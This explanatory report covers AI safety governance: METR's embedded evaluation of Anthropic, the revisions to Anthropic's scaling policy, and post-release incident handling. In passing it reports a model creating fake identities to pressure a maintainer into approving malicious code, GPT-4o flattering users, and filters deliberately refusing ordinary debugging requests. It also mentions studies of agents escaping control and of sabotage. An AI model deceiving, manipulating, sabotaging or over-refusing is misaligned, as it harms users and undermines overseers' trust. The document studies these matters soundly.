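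Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving rival developers confidential details that would speed up their work. This is a serious reason, because if competition pushes companies to neglect safety, publishing such details would increase the danger, and METR could hardly want that. But a company could use the same right to remove evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

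METR had prepared for this problem by keeping the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the topics it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. This is much better than a silent deletion, and it lets outsiders ask for the rest. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should seek the full study and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could read it without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors if they kept it secret.

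Companies do not always redact this much. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November question was more commercially sensitive because rivals would like to know how a company speeds up its research. Unfortunately, the speed of AI research is also one of the things the public has most reason to ask about.

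Midway through the November work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a financial auditor would not normally let a company withdraw a question halfway through.

### How independent can an evaluator be?

Anthropic accepts that its evaluators need independence, and says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied desks and equipment, and kept its power to require redactions.

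Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this amounts to a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. METR also has few staff compared with Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time.

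METR is fairly independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. Its personal ties are a harder problem. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A stricter rule could have kept this person off the project, but few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked for a developer, want to work for one, or live with someone who does.

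The most serious weakness is that evaluators depend on companies for access. METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator, choosing between two fair ways of wording a criticism, could favour the one more likely to preserve its access.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The daily work might be similar, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can penalise the bank. METR can only publish its findings, and sometimes a company can block even that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change any conclusions, but they worked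 under older terms that let the company veto the whole review. METR had also acknowledged in 2025 that its methods for reviewing such reports would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its reviews of the August report. Those reviews show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public and that Anthropic will let it, which is more than one would expect from Gyges's argument. But METR's conclusions posed little threat to the company. METR agreed each time that the catastrophic risk under review was low, and Amodei had already been warning that AI was speeding up AI research. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep using and the company disagrees.

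If a second team with the same access repeated the November study and also found a factor of about two, readers would have less need to trust METR. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too.

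### Government testers

A government institute does not need a developer's money, though its staff might hope to work there. It may also know classified details of how weapons work that a non-profit does not. Yet in Wang and colleagues' study, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. All sixteen companies had joined a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that they used it to share non-public information.

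These tests can reveal behaviour that a company would rather not publicise. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

But an agreement to test is another voluntary commitment. The company can decide when to hand over the model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a test that begins after release cannot inform the decision to release. Officials may also keep their results private, so the public gains nothing from the tests unless someone in government acts on the results.

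Governments can intervene when they want to. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, using an export-control directive and citing national security. This was a much stronger intervention than anything in the testing agreements, but it relied on export powers and did not settle whether Anthropic had kept its safety promises.

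Governments also rely on some of the same experts as the companies. METR works with the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give it access to their models. Sharing experts spreads scarce knowledge, but private and official evaluations may be less separate than they appear.

### Employees who speak up

A company's own staff can provide one kind of check that no outside evaluator can. An evaluator has to know what to ask for, but an employee may already know that a team skipped a test or that a manager changed a threshold after seeing the result.

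Companies can make it very costly for employees to speak out. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice once it became public. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish a whistleblowing policy and publicise it.

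In the institute's company survey, 16 of the 34 questions concern whistleblowing. This emphasis seems sensible, but a company can describe its hotline accurately without revealing whether employees are afraid to use it. The index therefore also considers how each company has treated people who raised concerns, although a clean record might mean either that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to speak up.

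Whistleblowers who report a broken voluntary commitment may have little legal protection, because whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. An engineer who told a journalist in 2024 that a company had ignored its own framework might have breached confidentiality without exposing a crime. California's Senate Bill 53 narrows this gap by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The engineer's position is still difficult if the framework is vague, because the company can reply that it considered "appropriate" safeguards and that the engineer merely disagreed with the result.

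Embedded evaluators might give worried employees someone to talk to besides the press. Amodei's description of their job includes reporting incidents and verifying that the company follows its safety commitments. If an employee told a METR evaluator about a skipped test, though, Anthropic could still require METR to redact the details. METR could then tell the public that something important was missing, but someone with the power to demand the details would have to obtain them.

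## What happens to a safety promise when keeping it becomes costly?

Outsiders can check whether a company is keeping a promise only until the company withdraws it. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and in February 2026 it withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, so anyone can follow what happened to the promise as the models became more capable.

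### The pause and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic's safety policy always had an exception, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's analysis for GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. From the second version, published in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could be true of an ordinary competitor in a hurry.

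This exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded in a personal post that it had been easy to get that impression, though Anthropic could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not correct the impression.

### Version 3.0, term by term

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Several earlier promises became recommendations. Anthropic made four more revisions by July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

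| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Changes by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Pause if safeguards are not ready, unless a rival is less careful | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show they are safe | Anthropic adds that it may also pause in other cases |
| **Security against theft by states** | Required at a future capability level | Recommended for the whole industry | None |
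| **Automated research** | First threshold is a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | One higher threshold, AI that fits two years of progress into one | Anthropic redefines the threshold twice |
| **Risk Reports** | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A published assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Anthropic must disclose redactions, but fewer staff see the full text |
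| **Safety Roadmap** | Higher safeguard levels mostly undefined | Public goals that are not binding | Anthropic reports two goals complete |

Anthropic weakened only its promises about more capable models, which were the ones likely to become expensive. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. It kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

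Anthropic's old and new policies both allow for careless rivals, but their defaults differ. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it is well ahead. With perfect information about its rivals, Anthropic might end up with much the same safeguards under either policy, but it admits that in many cases it won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the strict safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can keep the weaker ones unless it has "strong evidence" that its competitors are safe or "clear evidence" that they are far behind.

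The timing of the change to the research threshold also looks awkward. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own aims. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was meant to cover this, so the public lost less information than the timing might suggest. But the company's policy no longer required it to give that explanation.

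### Anthropic's three reasons

In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that some of the old one had worked, and gave three reasons for changing the rest.

The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the results are ready.

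Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety.

A company could not achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND said that reaching it was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

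Ambiguity is a better reason to write clearer thresholds than to drop the consequences of crossing them. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so an unclear threshold could still lead to stricter safeguards inside the company. But the ambiguity undermined the attempt to convince everyone else.

The impossibility of the highest safeguards is an odd reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because that is when a pause would have mattered. A company can refrain from training a model even if it can't stop the world's best spies. Anthropic's case therefore also depends on its claim that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral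 commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

That premise may well be true, but any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can invoke it, and most companies probably see themselves that way.

### Would a broken promise have been worse?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the third, because an honest weaker promise is better than a strong one that the company will not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead.

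Another problem, which Anthropic itself pointed out, is that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so could lead to a pause.

The argument for honesty is less convincing if the promise itself makes a pause more likely. Williams and Freund accept that it did to some extent. Releasing a model in defiance of a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will draw less attention. They were not very worried about losing this pressure because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In the earlier payoff table, a firm with a Fast rival earned 25 less by being Careful, so a promise to be careful would hold only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 25. For a company that can amend its own promise, the only penalty is embarrassment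 and lost trust.

Williams and Freund wish Anthropic had made more promises that it could keep even while racing its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. These promises would not stop a dangerous model by themselves, but outsiders could easily see if the company broke them.

They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports, and thought Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument required. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation, which partly answers the last criticism.

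### How rivals wrote their exceptions

Anthropic's competitors had already made some of their promises depend on what other developers did. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce any such change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

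These are real conditions, and the announcement would at least let outsiders know. But once a dangerous model is on the market, a developer can easily argue that a second one adds little risk. The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival is also weak if the rival's are poor enough. If the rival's safeguards stopped nobody, a filter that stopped one attacker in ten would meet the requirement.

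Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 framework. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved in the same direction a year later. Meta did not need a separate exception, because a model no more dangerous than a rival's could already be excused under its "uniquely enable" test.

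OpenAI's wording is the strictest of the three, because its safeguards remain the default until it announces otherwise.

### Telling revision from erosion

Companies should change their safety policies when they learn something. A 2023 rule that Anthropic could never amend would have been a poor guide to the models of 2026, most of which can act on their own in ways the 2023 models could not. But this kind of revision is hard to distinguish from erosion, in which a company weakens a rule because following it has become inconvenient.

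Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal in its Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. That is a good principle for any safety promise. When a company changes a promise, the test is whether it would have done so if keeping the old rule had not put it at a disadvantage.

Outsiders cannot know why a company changed a safety rule, but they can examine whether the old rule was about to restrict the company, whether it had learned something new about the danger or the safeguards, and whether the new rule would still prevent it from doing anything. The examples below apply these questions to some of Anthropic's changes.

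| Change | Was the old rule about to bind? | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2024:** routine tests every six months instead of three | Yes, Anthropic had just finished a round three days late | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Mostly revision |
| **May 2025:** required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Yes, Anthropic activated that level of safeguards the same month | Misuse through the product is a likelier route than theft | Looks like erosion |
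| **February 2026:** no general promise to pause | Not yet, but Anthropic thought the situation likely enough to prepare for | Rivals and governments had not joined in | Erosion, openly declared |
| **April 2026:** the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports | No | None needed | Strengthening |
| **July 2026:** new definition of the automated-research threshold | Yes, within days on one view | AI's help might only offset a slowdown elsewhere | Unclear |

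The May 2025 verdict is the harshest, and it could be wrong. Anthropic's reasoning about insiders may be sound, and few employees could steal a model anyway. But Anthropic narrowed the standard just as the company had to meet it, and justified the change with an argument instead of a new finding. A company that wants the benefit of the doubt should make such changes a year before it has to meet the standard, or ask an outsider to approve them.

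In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. However, METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the change took effect.

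One hard-to-fix problem with the test is that Anthropic can sincerely give a safety reason for almost any change that helps it compete. The company believes that its own success makes AI safer, so it sees any commercial setback as a setback for safety too. The observable signs therefore deserve more weight than the company's explanation, even when that explanation is honest.

### Meeting the threshold in November 2026

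Anthropic declared on 10 November, in a paragraph of a securities filing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of that paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

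The day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that it was not certain. Both statements can be true, because the declaration was based on forecasts about future models. Relying on forecasts is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot examine these forecasts, which were among the material METR could not publish.

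The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company has to carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results for outside review. It also has to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders paid to look for them through its bug bounty. That last goal is not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached a version of it on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target.

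Under the policy in force until February, a speed-up this dramatic would also have required much stronger security. If that security was not ready, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception. One promise in the current policy might apply. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. With rivals only months behind, Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence, so the promise applies mainly when delaying would least harm its competitive position.

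Still, the episode offers some support for Williams and Freund. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare the threshold met, when it could have waited for firmer evidence. It might have been slower to declare it met if doing so had required a pause.

### A delay that no promise required

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pause commitment. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and Judea Pearl, a pioneer of research on causal reasoning. The number of signatories shows that abandoning a promise can damage a company's reputation months later, though it does not show that the charge is true.

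On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive responded to the charge of racing, though not necessarily to the statement itself. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted to show by example that responsible practices were possible, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thought the industry had to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate", which would make them a poor example for other companies to follow.

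Amodei backed his argument with a costly delay. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November until January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

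Anthropic's six-week slowdown in November is the best evidence against the view that a company will always put speed first. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. Anthropic slowed down alone and without having promised to, though it had argued in February that it could not promise to stop alone.

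The delay's effect on safety is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how far the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic continued its other research, and the delayed training run can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime.

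Anthropic's stated aim was to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and Lifland's estimate does not measure either. Two to three days is a small gain if the aim was to give the world more time, but six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it barely changed when dangerous models arrive. To judge the work, outsiders would need to know what the company fixed and how much of it would have been fixed anyway.

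They also cannot be sure how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later training stages during the pause. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. An embedded evaluator could settle this by checking how the company used its computing power.

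Lifland was more impressed by a measure that sounds smaller. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

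Anthropic has not written either measure into its policy. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Amodei said he hoped to formalise these steps over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the experiment or start training early without breaking or amending a written rule.

### Shared limits on capability

A promise to slow down would be easier for a company to keep if its rivals made the same one. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up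 human control.

This is another if-then commitment, but the whole industry would share it. It could remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company, which was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its own promise. So far it is only a proposal and binds nobody.

It also brings back the problem of ambiguous thresholds. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, and a lower score means better prediction. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success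 at tasks and can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction.

The companies would also have to decide what happens when someone ignores a limit. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards in response to a rival's unsafe release. A shared limit would not last long if every member kept an exception like that.

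## How well can harm be limited after a model is released?

A developer that releases a flawed model can still try to limit the damage, whether or not it broke a promise by releasing it. Critics say fixes come after the harm or miss copies that the developer doesn't control. This is true of only some harms, and depends largely on how soon someone notices the problem.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the routine that cybersecurity teams follow when something goes wrong. Before release, a company prepares its tools and decides who is in charge. After release, its staff have to detect any problem, trace the cause, decide what to do, make the correction and check that it worked. OpenAI went through these steps in about a week in 2025.

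### A rollback that worked

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged angry or impulsive people instead of calming them. Users posted examples all weekend. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and that night, as a stopgap, it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

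On 2 May, OpenAI attributed the flattery to several training changes made at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. None of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users went well, and OpenAI relied on the trial, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to test for flattery and to hold back future launches over bad behaviour even when other test results looked good.

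Four days is fast, but OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, had an earlier version to return to, and was dealing with a fault that anyone could see within a few messages. Even so, users noticed the fault before OpenAI's tests detected it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Such incidents are typically technical failures, which automated monitors should detect more easily than harm to a person.

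### What each tool can stop

Rollback is one of several tools, and each has its own blind spots.

| Tool | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Usage monitoring** | Repeated or organised misuse, if someone acts on the alerts | Requests that look innocent, and harm that happens after the conversation |
| **Input and output filters** | Known kinds of dangerous request or answer, before the user gets a reply | New disguises, and tasks that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces |
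| **Account bans** | A known abuser | The same person with a new account, and harm from the model's ordinary behaviour |
| **Access limits** | Mass or automated abuse, and use by people the company has not vetted | Harm that needs only one answer, and misuse by an approved customer |
| **Model updates** | A fault in behaviour, for everyone who uses the hosted version | Abilities that the new training hides but does not remove |
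| **Rollback** | A fault that a recent update introduced | A fault that the earlier version shares |
| **Withdrawal** | All further use of the hosted model | Harm already done, and copies on other people's computers |

Companies usually combine these tools. A fast filter checks each message, a slower automated reviewer looks at anything suspicious, and periodic log searches look for patterns across many conversations. Making the system more sensitive catches more misuse but also sends staff more false alarms, and people who see hundreds of false alarms a day may miss a real case.

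Strict filters also block harmless requests, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the requests the company most wants to stop. If the filter already refuses some ordinary debugging questions, an attacker who gets slightly past it will reach only ordinary debugging help. As a result, legitimate programmers have some of their requests refused. They also lose some privacy, because Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

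Filters can also fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did for eleven months, so a company has to keep testing a correction long after making it.

Withdrawing a model limits harm more than any other response, but it is also the most disruptive. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become more reluctant to withdraw models once other businesses had built products on them, since a shutdown could break those products and send customers to a rival. Ordinary users can also resist. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

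### What a day's delay costs

Suppose a chatbot causes one serious harm in every 10 million conversations, and people have 500 million conversations with it a day. That makes 50 serious harms a day. If the developer takes 10 days to detect the problem and 4 more to fix it, the chatbot causes 14 × 50, or 700, serious harms before the fix.

Testing before release could easily miss a fault this rare. Testers would need about 30 million realistic conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

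| | Days to detect | Days to fix | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original case** | 10 | 4 | 700 |
| **A stopgap halves the harm during the fix** | 10 | 4 | 600 |
| **Faster fix** | 10 | 1 | 550 |
| **Faster detection** | 2 | 4 | 300 |
| **Both faster** | 2 | 1 | 150 |

Cutting a day from detection prevents as much harm as cutting a day from the fix, but in this example detection can be shortened by more days.

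The company could detect the problem in two days if people reported more of the harms. Suppose its staff recognise the pattern once they have ten reports, and people report only one harm in 50. The company then gets one report a day and needs ten days. If people reported one harm in ten, it would get five reports a day and need only two days. The total number of harms would fall from 700 to 300 without any improvement in the model, the filters or the engineers. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that all ten reports reach the same office and look alike.

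### Who can see the harm?

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes three kinds of information that have to be combined. Integration information covers which products contain the model and which industries rely on them. Usage information covers what people ask the model to do and how it responds. The third kind covers incidents and their wider effects on people.

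Information about a harm is often spread across different organisations. Microsoft has hosted a model from the French company Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. If a product like that harmed someone, its maker would know who the user was, the host would have a record of the traffic, and perhaps only a doctor would know about the injury.

Suppose all 50 daily harms in the example come from one tutoring app with 5 million conversations a day. The rate of harm is one in 10 million conversations across the whole model, but one in 100,000 within the app. A developer that could link the harms to the app could prevent 200 of them by cutting off the app on the tenth day, instead of spending four more days changing the model for everyone. American drug regulators make similar links by comparing doctors' reports with data on the whole population,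 and they can then add a warning to a drug or take it off the market.

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect more of this information from AI companies, but there are real objections. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a regulator. Figures on which industries use a model would interest the company's competitors, and a detailed account of successful misuse could teach others how to do it. Removing names helps protect privacy, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes still identify people.

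### The chatbot deaths

Lawsuits over suicides show how much a company can miss even when it has the whole conversation. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence and lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

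In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

A developer can see messages, but it usually can't see what happens after someone closes the app. If a user dies, the developer may learn of it only if relatives search the person's phone and come forward. Harm may also build up over thousands of messages, and a filter that checks each one separately would flag none of them.

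The California complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If that is true, the monitoring worked, and better detection would not have helped. The failure came at the next step, when someone should have decided what to do.

The number of such conversations makes that decision difficult. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them presumably did not become suicidal because of ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. A company would need an enormous staff to have a trained person read every one of those conversations promptly.

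Counting known deaths would not show whether chatbots are becoming safer. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched one public database for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only six of the 12 concerned an individual case. They also used OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use to estimate how many such conversations had taken place.

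| American conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **All such conversations** | 4 million | 12 million |
| **Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly** | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| **Share that went badly** | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, each conversation became safer, but the number of bad responses still rose because so many more people were having these conversations. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its models on especially challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those results to all conversations about suicide and to other companies' chatbots. The trend is also uncertain, since their own model gave only a 59 per cent chance that responses were getting safer as use grew. Nor does every bad response lead to an injury. Still, a dozen database entries clearly provide very little information about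 a problem of this size.

### What incident databases record

Three public collections hold most known AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined them, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

Collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they record what journalists notice, such as a car crash or a fake video of a politician. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. The collections also use different criteria. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. A rising total might mean that AI has become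 more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists cover it more.

Companies know about many incidents that newspapers never report, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe that developers have little incentive to share what they find. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by matching 1,901 incidents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

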